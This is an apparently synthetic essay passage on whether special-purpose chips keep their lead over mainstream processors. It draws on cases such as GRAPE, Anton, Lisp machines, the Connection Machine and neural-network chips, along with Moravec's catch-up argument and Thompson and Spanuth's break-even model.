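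A dedicated circuit needs no instructions, but it still has to store and move data, so specialisation brings a smaller gain for a whole application than for a single addition. Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips*, measured the gain for H.264 video compression. An Intel Pentium 4 running highly optimised software compressed 11 high-definition frames per second and used 2,023 millijoules per frame. A dedicated chip with a fifteenth of the silicon area compressed 30 frames per second and used 4 millijoules per frame. The dedicated chip's figures are adjusted to the Pentium's 90-nanometre node, so the 500-fold difference in energy comes from specialisation. If anything, the comparison understates the gain, because the Pentium's software took shortcuts that made its compression 20% less efficient.

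Hameed and colleagues customised a design with four simple general-purpose processors step by step to find out where the factor of 500 came from. Before customisation, this design also used about 500 times as much energy as the dedicated chip.

They calculated that efficiency would improve by less than a third without the energy for fetching and decoding instructions, and 20-fold if only the arithmetic units used energy. The remaining factor of 25 comes from the arithmetic itself, where video compression needs only simple operations on numbers of 8 to 16 bits.

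Next the researchers added instructions that apply one operation to as many as 18 numbers at once, as modern CPUs and GPUs do. This made the design 14 times as fast and cut its energy use per frame to a tenth, but it still used 50 times as much energy as the dedicated chip. About 90% of the energy still went to overhead, because each operation used so little that even a dozen or so together used far less than handling the instruction did.

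Most of the remaining gain came from circuits built for particular steps of the compression. For example, the encoder has to find the part of an earlier frame that best matches a block of 16 × 16 pixels. For each candidate, it adds up the absolute differences between the two blocks' pixels. Hameed and colleagues built an array that handles all 256 pixels in one clock cycle. They placed it next to a store that can shift the whole reference image in any direction in one cycle, so testing the next candidate requires hardly any new data from memory. Circuits like these let the design match the dedicated chip's speed while using less than three times its energy.

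The gain varied a lot between parts of the task. In the last stage of compression, which is mostly a chain of decisions that each depend on the one before, the custom circuits cut energy use only by a factor of eight. Hameed and colleagues also expect little benefit for programs that spend most of their energy on memory. Their final design was still a programmable processor, which a programmer could adapt to later changes in the algorithm, but its speed came from the special-purpose circuits inside it.

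A chip designer can use methods that would be too slow in software. Hsu, for example, had his chip recalculate the list of moves already tried instead of storing it. This took about 20 transistors per square of the board, while a memory for the list could have taken thousands, and it helped him fit the move generator on one chip. Programmers can likewise use methods that would be awkward to build as circuits, so a fair comparison should let each side use the method that suits it best.

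### GRAPE: computing gravity

Two research programmes kept redesigning their hardware long enough to test the constant-ratio argument. The older is GRAPE (short for "gravity pipe"), a family of Japanese computers that simulate stars and galaxies.

Every star attracts every other star, so a direct simulation of N stars needs about N² force calculations per time step. These calculations take most of the computing time, and they all use one short, fixed formula. An ordinary computer sends the positions of the stars to GRAPE, which returns the forces, and the ordinary computer does everything else. GRAPE computes the formula with a pipeline, which is a chain of arithmetic units that each perform one operation. Data for the pairs of stars passes through the chain one pair after another.

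Makino (2011), in *GRAPE Accelerators*, recalls that the project began in 1988 with people who knew only the electronics that physics students learn. Their first machine had about 100 standard chips on one hand-wired board. It used 8-bit numbers for most of the calculation, after the team worked out that the errors would be tolerable. GRAPE-2, finished in 1990, was much more accurate than the first machine and far faster than the workstations of the time.

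The next machines used custom chips. GRAPE-4, finished in 1995, had 1,728 of them and a peak speed of 1.1 trillion operations per second. GRAPE-6, finished in 2002, had 2,048 and reached 64 trillion. When they were finished, both had higher peak speeds than general-purpose supercomputers, but they could reach those speeds only on this kind of force calculation.

A GRAPE-6 chip was about 50 times as fast as a GRAPE-4 chip. The node had shrunk from 1 micron to 0.25 micron, which made room for 16 times as many circuits in the same area. The designers used the space for six pipelines, each three times as fast per clock cycle as GRAPE-4's single pipeline, and the clock frequency tripled, for a total speedup of 6 × 3 × 3 = 54. So almost all of the improvement came from smaller, faster transistors, as the constant-ratio argument requires. Speed doubled about every 1.2 years, slightly faster than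 the 1.5 years usual for CPUs at the time.

According to Makino, a GRAPE chip had a higher peak speed than a general-purpose processor made with technology five to ten years newer. The catch-up formula, with T = 1.5 years, converts this to a lead of at least 10 to 100 times. He attributes this lead to how the two kinds of chip use their transistors. GRAPE-6 had more than 300 arithmetic units in under 10 million transistors. A quad-core processor of 2007 had about a billion transistors and typically eight arithmetic units, so 99.9% of its transistors did something other than arithmetic. By 2010 even an Nvidia GPU needed nearly 100 times as many transistors per arithmetic unit as GRAPE-6. The comparison favours GRAPE somewhat, because most of its units worked at lower precision and each did only one job.

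### Anton: simulating molecules

Anton, built by D. E. Shaw Research, simulates proteins and other molecules. It calculates the forces on every atom, works out where the atoms will be about 2.5 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) later, and repeats. Many biologically important processes, such as the folding of some proteins, take around a millisecond, which is 400 billion steps. The steps must run in order, and adding processors to an ordinary computer cluster stops helping once the processors are exchanging data most of the time.

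The first Anton started running in October 2008 with 512 custom chips. Each chip had 32 fixed pipelines to calculate the forces between nearby atoms and programmable cores for less regular calculations. Messages between chips took tens of nanoseconds, compared with microseconds in an ordinary cluster.

*Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton* (Shaw, Dror and colleagues, 2009) reports that Anton simulated 16.4 microseconds per day on a standard test with 23,558 atoms. The best earlier result was 0.471 microseconds per day, on a cluster of 512 computers that left six of the eight cores in each computer idle to speed up communication. Clusters in normal use managed about 0.1. Anton was 35 times as fast as the earlier record and about 160 times as fast as a cluster in normal use. It needed about two months to simulate a millisecond, which would take 27 years at 0.1 microseconds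 per day.

Part of the lead came from choosing algorithms to suit the hardware. Simulation programs calculate electrical forces between nearby atoms pair by pair and approximate the more distant ones on a grid. Shaw and colleagues extended the range of the pair calculations and made the grid coarser. This roughly halved the speed of an ordinary processor but more than doubled Anton's, because its fixed pipelines made pair calculations so fast. They also avoided floating-point numbers almost entirely. An adder for fixed-point numbers, whose scale the designer sets in advance, takes up about a tenth of the area of a floating-point adder.

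The company has redesigned the chip twice. *The ASIC* (Adams, Batson and colleagues, 2021) dates the finished 90-nanometre design to 2007, the 40-nanometre design to 2012 and the 7-nanometre design to 2020. The number of transistors rose from 0.2 billion to 2 billion and then to 31.8 billion.

*Anton 2* (2014) reports a speed of 85 microseconds per day on the same test, 180 times that of any general-purpose machine. The best general-purpose result must therefore have been about 0.47 microseconds per day, the same as in 2009. Either nobody had beaten the old record in five years, or the comparison reused it. *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) claims that its machine is more than 100 times as fast as any other available supercomputer and roughly ten times as fast as Anton 2. These claims suggest that Anton 2 was still about ten times as fast as general-purpose machines after seven years. This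 is close to the formula's prediction that, with T = 1.5 years, a 180-fold lead shrinks to sevenfold in that time.

| Machine | In use | Process node | Lead over general-purpose hardware of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAPE-2 | 1990 | standard parts | "much faster" than workstations |
| GRAPE-4 | 1995 | 1 micron | higher peak speed than supercomputers |
| GRAPE-6 | 2002 | 0.25 micron | chip ahead of CPUs with technology 5 to 10 years newer |
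| Anton 1 | 2008 | 90 nm | 35 times the record, about 160 times normal use |
| Anton 2 | 2014 | 40 nm | 180 times |
| Anton 3 | 2021 | 7 nm | more than 100 times |

Anton's lead has stayed in the same range for three generations, even though eight years separated the last two designs. Anton's builders made these comparisons themselves, although for Anton 3 they took most of the competing machines' results from published sources. In lecture notes, Sussman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, repeats the claim that Anton 3 is over 100 times as fast as large GPU clusters, but puts its energy efficiency at only about ten times that of a GPU.

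### Who pays for the next chip

The constant-ratio argument holds only if someone pays for every redesign. GRAPE's leaders faced this problem once GRAPE-6 was complete. Makino estimated that another machine with fixed pipelines would need a grant of about $15 million in 2003 or 2004, three times what GRAPE-6 had received. He considered that far too much for a narrow field within theoretical astrophysics.

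In 2004 the team won a grant for GRAPE-DR, a chip with 512 small programmable processors that could also handle other scientific calculations. Makino had expected this flexibility to reduce speed. A card with four of the chips was typically at least twice as fast as the best reported GPU results, a much smaller lead than the fixed pipelines had had over CPUs. He doubted that this lead was enough, because mass production made GPUs so cheap.

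Anton has a private backer. The Next Platform's *Anton Sequel Makes Stronger Case for Custom Supercomputing* describes D. E. Shaw Research as the creation of David E. Shaw, who pioneered quantitative finance. The Next Platform put the Anton 3 team at just under 40 people, who designed, built, tested and programmed the machine. The company doesn't depend on selling Anton machines. According to ACCESS, a US programme that provides researchers with computing resources, the company lent a 128-chip Anton 2 to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center free for non-commercial research, and the National Institutes of Health supported the hosting.

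No such backer appeared for chess after Hydra's sponsors withdrew in 2009. Hyatt had written only that Hsu *could* build another untouchable machine (emphasis in original).

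## The view that mainstream processors catch up

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that special-purpose computers usually lose their lead before anyone can make good use of them. He argued this in 1998 when answering comments on his article about when computers would match the human brain. In the article, he claimed that AI had made little progress for 30 years because its computers hadn't improved. AI's pioneers had machines that ran a million instructions per second (1 MIPS) in 1960, and a typical AI workstation was no faster in 1990.

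Hanson (1998), an economist, asked in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* whether Moravec's claim was about the typical researcher's computer or the fastest one available. If it was about the fastest, Hanson said, Moravec needed evidence, because Hanson thought some AI researchers had used Connection Machines before 1990. These were large computers with thousands of simple processors working in parallel.

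Moravec replied that AI had never had enough money for a real supercomputer, and that robotics groups had wasted a lot of effort trying to build cheap special-purpose ones for vision. He wrote that the hardware and compilers (the programs that translate code into machine instructions) always took about five years to work well enough to use. By then, general-purpose computers offered the same power for less money.

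His main example was the CM-2 Connection Machine, which he used in 1992 during a sabbatical at its maker, Thinking Machines. He wanted it to run a program that turned a robot's sensor readings into a map. The program repeatedly had to align two separate grids, and the processors lost so much time exchanging data that none of his half-dozen versions got more than about 40 MIPS out of 4,096 processors. The Sparc-2 workstation on his desk ran at 20 MIPS, so two of them would have matched that speed and been cheaper and much more convenient.

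Hanson didn't dispute any of this, and went on to ask whether AI would progress faster with fewer researchers and more computing power for each. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect at Netrix, challenged the argument about hardware. He agreed that specialised hardware had generally been more trouble than it was worth, but thought Deep Blue might be an exception. He guessed that one of its chess evaluators would fit on a $20 FPGA, so 256 of them would cost less than $6,000 and could be reprogrammed for other work. FPGAs were mass-market parts, so he expected such a machine to improve about as fast as general-purpose computers.

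Moravec accepted the point and added two examples, the signal-processing chips in modems and the graphics hardware in PCs. But he thought even these advantages might not last. Motorola was leaving the hardware modem business because ordinary processors could now do the same work in software.

Dann Corbit (2004), in *Re: Hydra Mystery Remains Unsolved*, took a similar view of chess machines. Another member of the Computer Chess Club forum had called Hydra a "wake up call". Corbit agreed that Hydra might be the strongest chess player money could buy, but predicted that any Hydra machine would be outclassed in a few years and Deep Blue in less than ten.

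Corbit was probably right about Deep Blue, judging by playing strength, since Deep Fritz was most likely about as good by late 2006. Nobody can check his prediction about Hydra in the same way, because Hydra played its last games in June 2006. He also expected software to become faster than Hydra within a few years, which was too optimistic. Hydra examined about 19 times as many positions per second as the 2006 version of Deep Fritz, and PCs would have needed another six years to close that gap if their speed doubled every 1.5 years.

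### How a lead can disappear before launch

Moravec's argument is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that designers plan a chip A times as fast as the CPUs on sale when they start, that they take D years to finish, and that CPUs double in speed every T years. The lead on launch day is then

A / 2^(D/T).

If a custom chip launches after a five-year delay and mainstream processors double in performance every 1.5 years, a planned tenfold lead is gone by launch. A planned hundredfold lead shrinks to tenfold by launch and, by the catch-up formula, lasts another five years.

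The loss is larger if CPUs improve faster. *AI's Sudden Boil*, a slide that summarises Moravec's data, shows the power available to AI programs doubling every year from 1990 and reaching 1,000 MIPS in 2000. At that rate, a five-year delay would erase a 32-fold lead.

Part of the delay comes after the chip is finished. A new CPU can run existing programs on the day it goes on sale, but an unusual machine needs new compilers, new programs and people who know how to write them. Moravec's five years included the wait for working compilers. D should therefore extend until customers can do useful work, which may be long after the first chip comes back from the factory.

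A custom chip may also start from an older manufacturing process. Rückert and Merényi (2012) write in *Parallel Neural Hardware* that the independent teams designing neural-network chips from the late 1980s had access only to processes one or two generations behind those of the big semiconductor companies, which could also sell at mass-production prices. Suppose an older process puts a design two years behind, on top of a five-year delay. CPUs become about 25 times as fast in those seven years, so the designers would need to plan a 25-fold lead just to match them at launch.

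Small sales make all of this worse, because they leave a company with less money to replace its current product while CPUs keep improving.

These steps don't show that a custom chip has to lose. Designers can plan for the CPUs they expect at launch rather than those on sale when they start, and they can shorten development. The GRAPE team finished its second machine in 1990, two years after the project began. Designers can also choose a task with a very large specialisation gain. Anton ran about 160 times as fast as a cluster in normal use, so even if a five-year delay had cut that lead by a factor of ten, it would still have been about 16 times as fast. Moravec's argument works best against chips with a roughly tenfold lead, and a large part of the disagreement is over how many useful tasks offer much more than that.

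### Lisp machines

Lisp was the main programming language of AI research in the 1970s and 1980s. A variable in a Lisp program can hold a whole number at one moment and a fraction or a piece of text the next, so the computer has to check the type of each value before every operation. On an ordinary CPU, these checks take extra instructions. A Lisp machine stored a type tag with each word of memory, and its circuits checked the tags with almost no loss of time.

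*The Lisp Machine* (Withington, 1991) describes the machines' history from inside Symbolics, the best-known maker. The first ones cost $150,000 and were about as big as a VAX-11/780, a minicomputer usually shared by many people. By 1991 the processor fit on one or two chips, on a $10,000 board that plugged into an Apple Macintosh. Symbolics had therefore redesigned its hardware several times, as the constant-ratio argument requires. But its market was so small that it couldn't afford the latest manufacturing technology, and its machines were always a few generations behind.

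Even so, Lisp machines don't seem to have lost on speed. Withington claims that companies selling Lisp for the newest workstations admitted that Lisp machines still matched or beat those workstations on Lisp benchmarks. He worked for Symbolics and gives no figures, so this is weak evidence. But Symbolics co-founder Dan Weinreb says much the same in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, where he explains why the company failed. He writes that new compilers made Lisp on ordinary workstations "not quite as good as ours, but good enough for most purposes".

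Workstations also ran a growing collection of Unix programs that Symbolics machines didn't. Few software companies wanted to write products that only worked on special hardware. Weinreb can name only one that did, ICAD, which made a computer-aided design system. Workstation makers could buy ever faster and cheaper CPUs from Intel, Motorola and IBM, and Symbolics found it hard to keep up.

Then the market collapsed. Many customers had bought Lisp machines to run expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. In about 1988 there was a backlash against the hype around expert systems. The US defence research agency DARPA, which had funded many of the buyers, cut its spending on AI. Symbolics had also signed long leases on offices and a factory for growth that did not happen. It eventually stopped designing its own processors and sold a board built around a standard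 chip, the DEC Alpha.

Lisp machines failed mainly because of price and software, and to a lesser extent because demand for AI collapsed. It's hard to say how long they would have lasted in a healthy market. Withington found that some of the newest general-purpose processors of 1991 supported tagged data, as Lisp machines did, so mainstream chips were catching up partly by adopting features of the special-purpose ones.

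### The Connection Machine

Danny Hillis designed the Connection Machine as a graduate student at MIT and co-founded Thinking Machines in 1983 to build it. The first model, the CM-1, had about 64,000 simple processors, each working on one bit at a time, and all carried out the same instruction at once. This design suited image analysis and other tasks where the same step applies to every point of a grid.

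Taubes (1995) reports in *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* that Thinking Machines announced the CM-1 in May 1985 at $5 million, though the Computer History Museum's *CM-1* gives $2.5 million for the full machine. The CM-1 couldn't run Fortran, the standard language of scientific computing, and had no hardware for floating-point arithmetic, which most scientific work requires. The company sold seven, most of them with subsidies from DARPA. Howard Resnikov, a research director who had argued for a more flexible design, thought that building the CM-1 for AI had set the company back three years in the wider market.

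The CM-2, announced in April 1986, could run Fortran and had floating-point processors. According to Dave Waltz, who led the company's AI group, many early customers did most of their computing on the floating-point processors and ignored the 64,000 simple processors that made the design unusual.

The CM-2 was very fast on problems that suited it. In his survey *Ultracomputers* (1992), the computer designer Gordon Bell notes that the machine, using 32-bit numbers, recorded the highest speed in a yearly prize for parallel computing in 1989 and 1990. But he says that its approach suited only a few very large problems and was uneconomical for a normal mix of jobs.

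Moravec's 1992 test put the CM-2 at a disadvantage because the design was already six years old. If a typical AI workstation ran at 1 MIPS as late as 1990, as he claimed in his article, then the CM-2's 40 MIPS would have been impressive in 1986, even on a program that suited the machine badly. This fits his argument about delay well, since the CM-2's lead had shrunk by the time he tried to use it, when he had a 20-MIPS computer on his desk.

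Thinking Machines switched to standard microprocessors for its next model, the CM-5, after 18 months of internal argument. Some of the chips weren't ready, and the CM-5 was slower than the CM-2 when the company announced it in October 1991. In August 1991, the *Wall Street Journal* had revealed that DARPA had subsidised the sale of about 24 Connection Machines, and the government ended the arrangement. The company lost $17 million in 1992 and filed for bankruptcy in August 1994.

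The company was already selling machines with off-the-shelf chips when it went bankrupt, although people often cite the bankruptcy as a defeat for custom hardware. Its sales had peaked at about $65 million in 1990, when it still sold the custom design. Few customers wanted that design without a subsidy, mainly because it was hard to program and fast only on certain problems, and this is better evidence against it than the bankruptcy. Mismanagement and the loss of government money explain much of what happened later.

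### Neural-network chips

Neural networks were popular in the late 1980s, and many companies built chips for them. Computer Architecture Today, a blog by researchers in the field, lists products from Intel, IBM, Siemens, Philips, Texas Instruments and others. Intel's ETANN, from 1989, had 64 artificial neurons and 10,240 connections on a one-micron process, according to WikiChip's *ETANN*. It was analog, meaning it represented numbers as continuous electrical quantities instead of digits. Analog chips were fast, but their designers worried about precision.

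Rückert and Merényi say that all these chips had trouble keeping up with Moore's law as microprocessors, signal-processing chips and FPGAs grew faster. They don't give speeds, but a mid-1990s project at Berkeley shows how large a lead was possible. In *SPERT-II*, Wawrzynek, Asanovic and colleagues report that they first considered an extremely specialised chip for their work on speech recognition, but decided against it because their algorithms kept changing. Instead, they combined a small general-purpose processor with eight parallel pipelines for 16-bit arithmetic, which earlier experiments had shown to be precise enough for training neural networks.

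Wawrzynek and colleagues compared their chip with two workstations running carefully optimised code. In training a large speech network, it was 19 times as fast as a mid-range Sun and 4.6 times as fast as a high-end IBM. With a smaller network, it was 8 and 3.3 times as fast. If CPUs doubled in speed every 1.5 years, the 4.6-fold lead would last a little over three years. A more specialised chip might have had a larger lead, as they say of one from Siemens, but it would have needed much more supporting hardware and been useful for fewer programs.

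Wawrzynek and colleagues also point out that speeding up only the neural-network arithmetic leaves the rest of the application as slow as before. Suppose a speech program spends 80% of its time on the network, and a special chip makes that part 20 times as fast. The running time falls from 1 to 0.2 + 0.8/20 = 0.24, so the whole program runs about four times as fast. This limit, Amdahl's law, applies to every chip that takes over part of a job. If CPU speed doubled every 1.5 years, CPUs would match the fourfold speedup in three years, but would need six and a half years to match a 20-fold speedup of the whole program.

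The neural-network chips could be faster than CPUs, but their lead over the best CPUs was often too small to justify the cost and trouble. Demand was also weak. The Computer History Museum says that neural networks stayed in the background through several "AI winters", periods when funding dried up, until computers became powerful enough for much larger networks about a decade ago. The designs had a lot in common with today's AI chips. MANTRA I, a 1990s machine, passed data through a grid of up to 40 × 40 processors, much as current accelerators do.

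### The attack of the killer micros

The dispute over supercomputers was slightly different. A Cray was a general-purpose computer because it could run any program, but its processors were expensive custom designs that the company made in small numbers. They ran vector code, which applies the same operation to long lists of numbers, much faster than scalar code, which handles numbers one at a time and often branches.

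In October 1989, Eugene Brooks of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory claimed in an online discussion that the best microprocessors (CPUs on a single chip) were faster than any supercomputer on scalar code. He called them "killer micros" and thought custom CPUs were doomed in that market. Hugh LaMaster (1989) of NASA's Ames Research Center replied that he had been arguing only a couple of years earlier that supercomputers did scalar work more cheaply.

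Brooks explained the economics that November, after Evans & Sutherland gave up its supercomputer, the ES-1. In Stein and Brooks (1989), *Evans and Sutherland quits the superbusiness*, he says that killer micros are expensive custom designs too, but their makers spread the cost over a huge number of chips. The Cray-3 had cost more than $100 million to develop, for a market of perhaps a few tens of machines. With 30 sales, each buyer would pay over $3 million for development alone.

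The next March, *Killer Micros and vectorized code* (Brooks, 1990) compared IBM's new RS/6000 workstation with one processor of a Cray Y-MP. Brooks put the prices at $13,000 and about $3 million. He expected the faster IBM model to beat the Cray on a simulation of a communications network. On a physics simulation with a lot of branching, it reached nearly 90% of the Cray's speed. On 24 short test programs, most of them vector code, it averaged between a fifth and a third of the Cray's speed, depending on the type of average.

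At those prices, the IBM delivered roughly 50 to 75 times as much speed per dollar, even on the programs that favoured the Cray. The advantage was probably smaller in practice, since Brooks took the $13,000 from a newspaper advertisement and a Cray came with a far better memory system. Brooks claimed only that micros did scalar work for a hundredth of the price.

Others in the discussion thought price was the wrong test. John McCalpin (1989) wrote in *Re: ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS* that several of his programs ran over 100 times as fast on a supercomputer, the ETA-10G, as on a workstation with a MIPS R3000 chip. He needed hundreds of hours on the ETA-10G, which would have taken more than a year on the workstation. But the ETA-10G was only 20 times as fast as a newer workstation with vector hardware. Anyone who got less than 1.2 hours a day on the supercomputer would finish sooner on the newer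 workstation, because the workstation could run all day.

Ed Hamrick, an engineer at the supercomputer maker Convex, argued that personal workstations sat idle most of the time. If each user has 0.1 jobs running on average, a workstation is idle about 90% of the time, while one machine shared by 20 such users is idle only 14% of the time. Brooks agreed, but said this was a reason to put many microprocessors into a shared computer, not to buy custom processors.

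Bell found that machines based on microprocessors were also quicker to develop, taking about three years compared with four to five for traditional supercomputers. At a doubling every 1.5 years, one or two extra years put a machine behind by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5. He estimated that supercomputers delivered 500 to 1,000 operations per second per dollar in 1992, compared with 5,000 for the chips in leading workstations.

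Bell went further and advised the US government to wait. Intel was offering a machine with a peak speed of 1.8 trillion operations per second for $300 million, or 6,000 operations per second per dollar. He expected 25,000 per dollar by 1995, which would lower the price of a trillion operations per second to about $40 million. In the meantime, the government could spend the money on software and training. Intel's machine already used microprocessors, so the advice applied not only to custom chips but to any very large purchase, which soon looks expensive when hardware improves this fast.

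Cray itself eventually adopted workstation chips. Its T3D and T3E used DEC Alpha processors to reduce costs, according to ADMIN Magazine's *A Brief History of Supercomputers*. Custom supercomputer processors lost mainly on price. They were also slower on scalar code, but they were still faster on long vectors when people began to abandon them.

### Custom chips that survived

These cases may make special-purpose hardware look worse than it was, because people remember the expensive failures. Plenty of special-purpose hardware did well in the same years, including GRAPE and Deep Blue. Moravec himself named graphics and signal-processing hardware as successes. Rückert and Merényi even count signal-processing chips among the standard parts that outpaced the neural-network chips.

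Graphics and signal-processing chips had a mass market, so their makers could pay for new designs and good manufacturing processes just as CPU makers could. According to Rückert and Merényi, demand for faster and sharper graphics drove GPUs to more than 1,000 cores by 2012. The buyers of Lisp machines, Connection Machines and neural-network chips were laboratories and a few large companies. Brooks's point about development costs explains this pattern better than the idea that specialised circuits are bound to fall behind, and it would apply equally to a general-purpose processor that few people bought.

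The outcome also depends on whether a task keeps needing more speed. An ordinary telephone line can carry only so much data, so once a CPU could easily handle a modem's work, a special chip had no purpose, even if it was still more efficient. In his last reply to Moravec, Clemmensen agreed that telephone modems had moved into software, but said that ADSL modems, which send data much faster over the same wires, needed special hardware again. He expected hardware designers to keep finding harder jobs as CPUs took over the old ones.

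## The view that slowing CPUs have tipped the balance to custom chips

Moravec and Brooks wrote when CPUs doubled in speed every year or two. If CPUs improve more slowly, a custom chip keeps its lead for longer, leaving more time to recover its design cost. Neil Thompson of MIT and Svenja Spanuth of RWTH Aachen University make this case in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, a 2018 working paper that became a shorter article in 2021. They agree that mainstream processors won in most markets until at least the mid-2000s, but attribute this to unusually fast CPU progress that has since ended.

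Thompson and Spanuth compare the CPU with the electric motor. In 1917 a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35, more than a quarter of an average household's monthly income. Hamilton-Beach offered a separate home motor for $11.50, which could drive several hand-operated appliances. If motors had improved as fast as processors later did, one standard model might have become strong enough for a blender and cheap enough for a small fan. But motors improved slowly, and manufacturers ended up giving each appliance its own kind of motor. Thompson and Spanuth expect processors to become specialized in the same way.

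### The cycle and its reversal

Economists use the term "general purpose technology" for a product that many industries can use and that keeps improving as its market grows. Sales pay for improvements, which attract more buyers. For CPUs, this cycle began in 1969, when the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for a calculator chip. Intel instead designed a processor that could run calculator software or other programs. In the decade to 2017, Intel was able to spend $183 billion on research and new factories.

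Thompson and Spanuth argue that this cycle can also run in reverse. When new CPUs are only slightly better, people keep their old ones longer. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that PC owners were waiting five to six years before buying a new computer, up from four. The cost of chip factories and manufacturing processes was rising by 13% a year, while chip sales grew by only 5%. Users who need much more speed switch to specialised chips, which leaves CPU makers with less money to develop the next generation. CPUs then improve even more slowly, so more users switch.

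### The break-even model

The working paper compares one specialised chip with a series of improving CPUs that costs the same. The buyer should choose whichever option does more computing over the whole period. The paper uses this comparison to calculate how many specialised chips a maker has to sell.

The first step is to find the price of the specialised chip. Thompson and Spanuth assume that either kind of chip costs $50 to manufacture and that each CPU carries another $50 of fixed costs, for a total of $100. The specialised chip has a one-off cost of $30 million, which its maker spreads over N chips. If a buyer uses each CPU for four years, the money for one specialised chip would pay for CPUs for

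L = 4 × (50 + 30,000,000/N) / 100 years.

With 83,000 chips, each costs about $411, as much as four CPUs, and L is about 16 years.

The second step is to find the average speed of the CPUs over those years. If CPUs improve by a fraction g each year, their average speed, relative to the first one, is

((1 + g)^L − 1) / (L × ln(1 + g)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The specialised chip has to be at least this many times as fast as the first CPU.

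Thompson and Spanuth take g, the yearly improvement in CPU performance per dollar, from US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. It was 48% in 2000–2004, 29% in 2004–2008 and 8% in 2008–2013. At 48%, the last CPU in the 16-year series is more than 600 times as fast as the first, and the average CPU is about 100 times as fast. A specialised chip with a market of 83,000 therefore needed a hundredfold speed-up. At 8%, the last CPU is less than four times as fast as the first and the average is about twice as fast, so a twofold speed-up is enough.

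| Speed-up from specialisation | Chips needed if CPUs improve 48% a year | Chips needed if CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10-fold | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

Under the catch-up formula, a tenfold lead lasts about 6 years if CPUs improve by 48% a year, but 30 years if they improve by 8%.

Estimates of the speed-up vary widely. Thompson and Spanuth consider tenfold realistic, based on Google's first TPU. They also cite Nvidia's own claims for GPUs, which range from 5-fold for a plasma physics program to more than 35-fold for an image-recognition network. But they note that researchers at Intel, a CPU maker, found an average advantage of only about 2.5-fold after optimising the CPU software.

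New hardware often needs new software. Thompson and Spanuth estimate $11 per line of code, assuming that a programmer writes five lines an hour. Rewriting a program of 100,000 lines would cost about $1 million, which is little compared with the $30 million for the chip. Rewriting Microsoft Office, with about 45 million lines, would cost about $500 million. The number of chips needed in the model rises in proportion to the one-off cost, so adding $500 million to the $30 million would multiply every number in the table by almost 18. Someone who has rewritten a program for a specialised chip would also need a large improvement in CPUs to justify the cost of rewriting it again to switch back.

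The model assumes that buyers keep specialised chips for unrealistically long periods. With 15,000 buyers, a chip costs $2,050, as much as 20 CPUs, and has to compete for 82 years. This hardly matters for a hundredfold speed-up, since even 20 CPUs working in parallel would be only a fifth as fast. It matters much more for the twofold result, where the chip has 81,000 buyers and costs as much as four CPUs. A buyer who replaces all hardware every four years, and whose work can be divided efficiently, would do better to buy four CPUs at once and get four times the speed. The twofold result therefore depends on the buyer keeping the chip for about 17 years or being unable to use several CPUs together. However, the model leaves out electricity, which would usually favour the specialised chip.

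### Did CPU progress really slow to 8%?

The 8% figure is the most disputed number in the argument. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, explain why the official price index may have missed much of the progress. The index follows the price of each chip model over time. This worked while Intel cut the prices of older chips when better ones came out. It did so within a year for every desktop model introduced in 2000 and 2001, but only about 20% of the time for models introduced after 2009. If Intel releases a chip twice as fast as last year's at the same price and leaves the old chip's price alone, buyers get twice the speed for their money, but the index shows no change.

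Byrne and colleagues instead used the prices of chips early in their life to estimate how the price of a given level of performance changed. In an earlier version of the study, they found that this price fell by 43% a year from 2008 to 2013, compared with 8% in the official index. A dollar therefore bought 75% more performance each year. At that rate, a tenfold lead lasts only about four years, and a chip with a twofold speed-up would need a market of about five million, rather than 81,000.

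The same conversion from prices to performance affects Thompson and Spanuth's own numbers. A chart in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* labels the 48% and 8% as yearly price declines, but the text treats them as yearly gains in performance per dollar. The difference is small for 8%, but if prices fall by 48%, a dollar buys 92% more. Using 92% in the model would raise the market needed for a hundredfold chip in 2000–2004 from 83,000 to about 150,000. The shift towards custom chips in the official data would then be bigger than Thompson and Spanuth report.

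In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm (2020) built a price index from detailed chip characteristics, Intel's list prices and retail prices, and found that prices had fallen much more slowly over the previous decade. He thinks findings of no slowdown most likely result from leaving important variables out of the statistical model. A benchmark score may measure how useful a chip is to its buyer, but other features affect what it costs to make, and Flamm argues that a price model should include both.

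Performance per dollar can also be estimated roughly without such a model. Byrne and colleagues report that the performance of new desktop chips, counting all their cores, rose by 29% a year from 2004 to 2013. The average list price of new chips fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, with no sign of a slowdown towards the end. Together, these imply that performance per dollar grew by about 45% a year. That is far above 8%, but it applies only to programs that use all the cores, and actual selling prices may have differed from Intel's list. The slowdown is much less in doubt for programs that run on a single core.

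### CPU and GPU growth since then

Prather (2024), in *KHARMA*, compares how quickly CPUs and GPUs have improved to justify writing a new program for simulating gas around black holes. On a common benchmark, the speed of a single CPU core has grown by about 9% a year since 2008. The speed of a whole CPU has grown by about 32% a year, because makers keep adding cores. GPU speed at 64-bit arithmetic grew by about 40% a year between 2006 and 2023.

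At these rates, over ten years a single core becomes 2.3 times as fast, a whole CPU 16 times and a GPU 30 times. The GPU's speed therefore grows 13 times as much as a single core's, but less than twice as much as a whole CPU's. The comparison isn't quite even, because the CPU figures come from tests of general work and the GPU figures from arithmetic speed alone. Prather also excluded the GPU's Tensor Cores because they work at lower precision. Still, the comparison suggests that programs that can't be split into parallel pieces have lost most from the slowdown, and those programs couldn't make good use of a GPU or most custom chips anyway.

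In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman finds that the performance of AI chips grew by 36% a year at 16-bit precision, with further gains from Tensor Cores and new number formats. The newest data on price come from Epoch AI, which estimates that the performance per dollar of all the major AI chips sold each quarter grew by about 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). This is almost exactly the rate that Thompson and Spanuth use for CPUs in 2000–2004.

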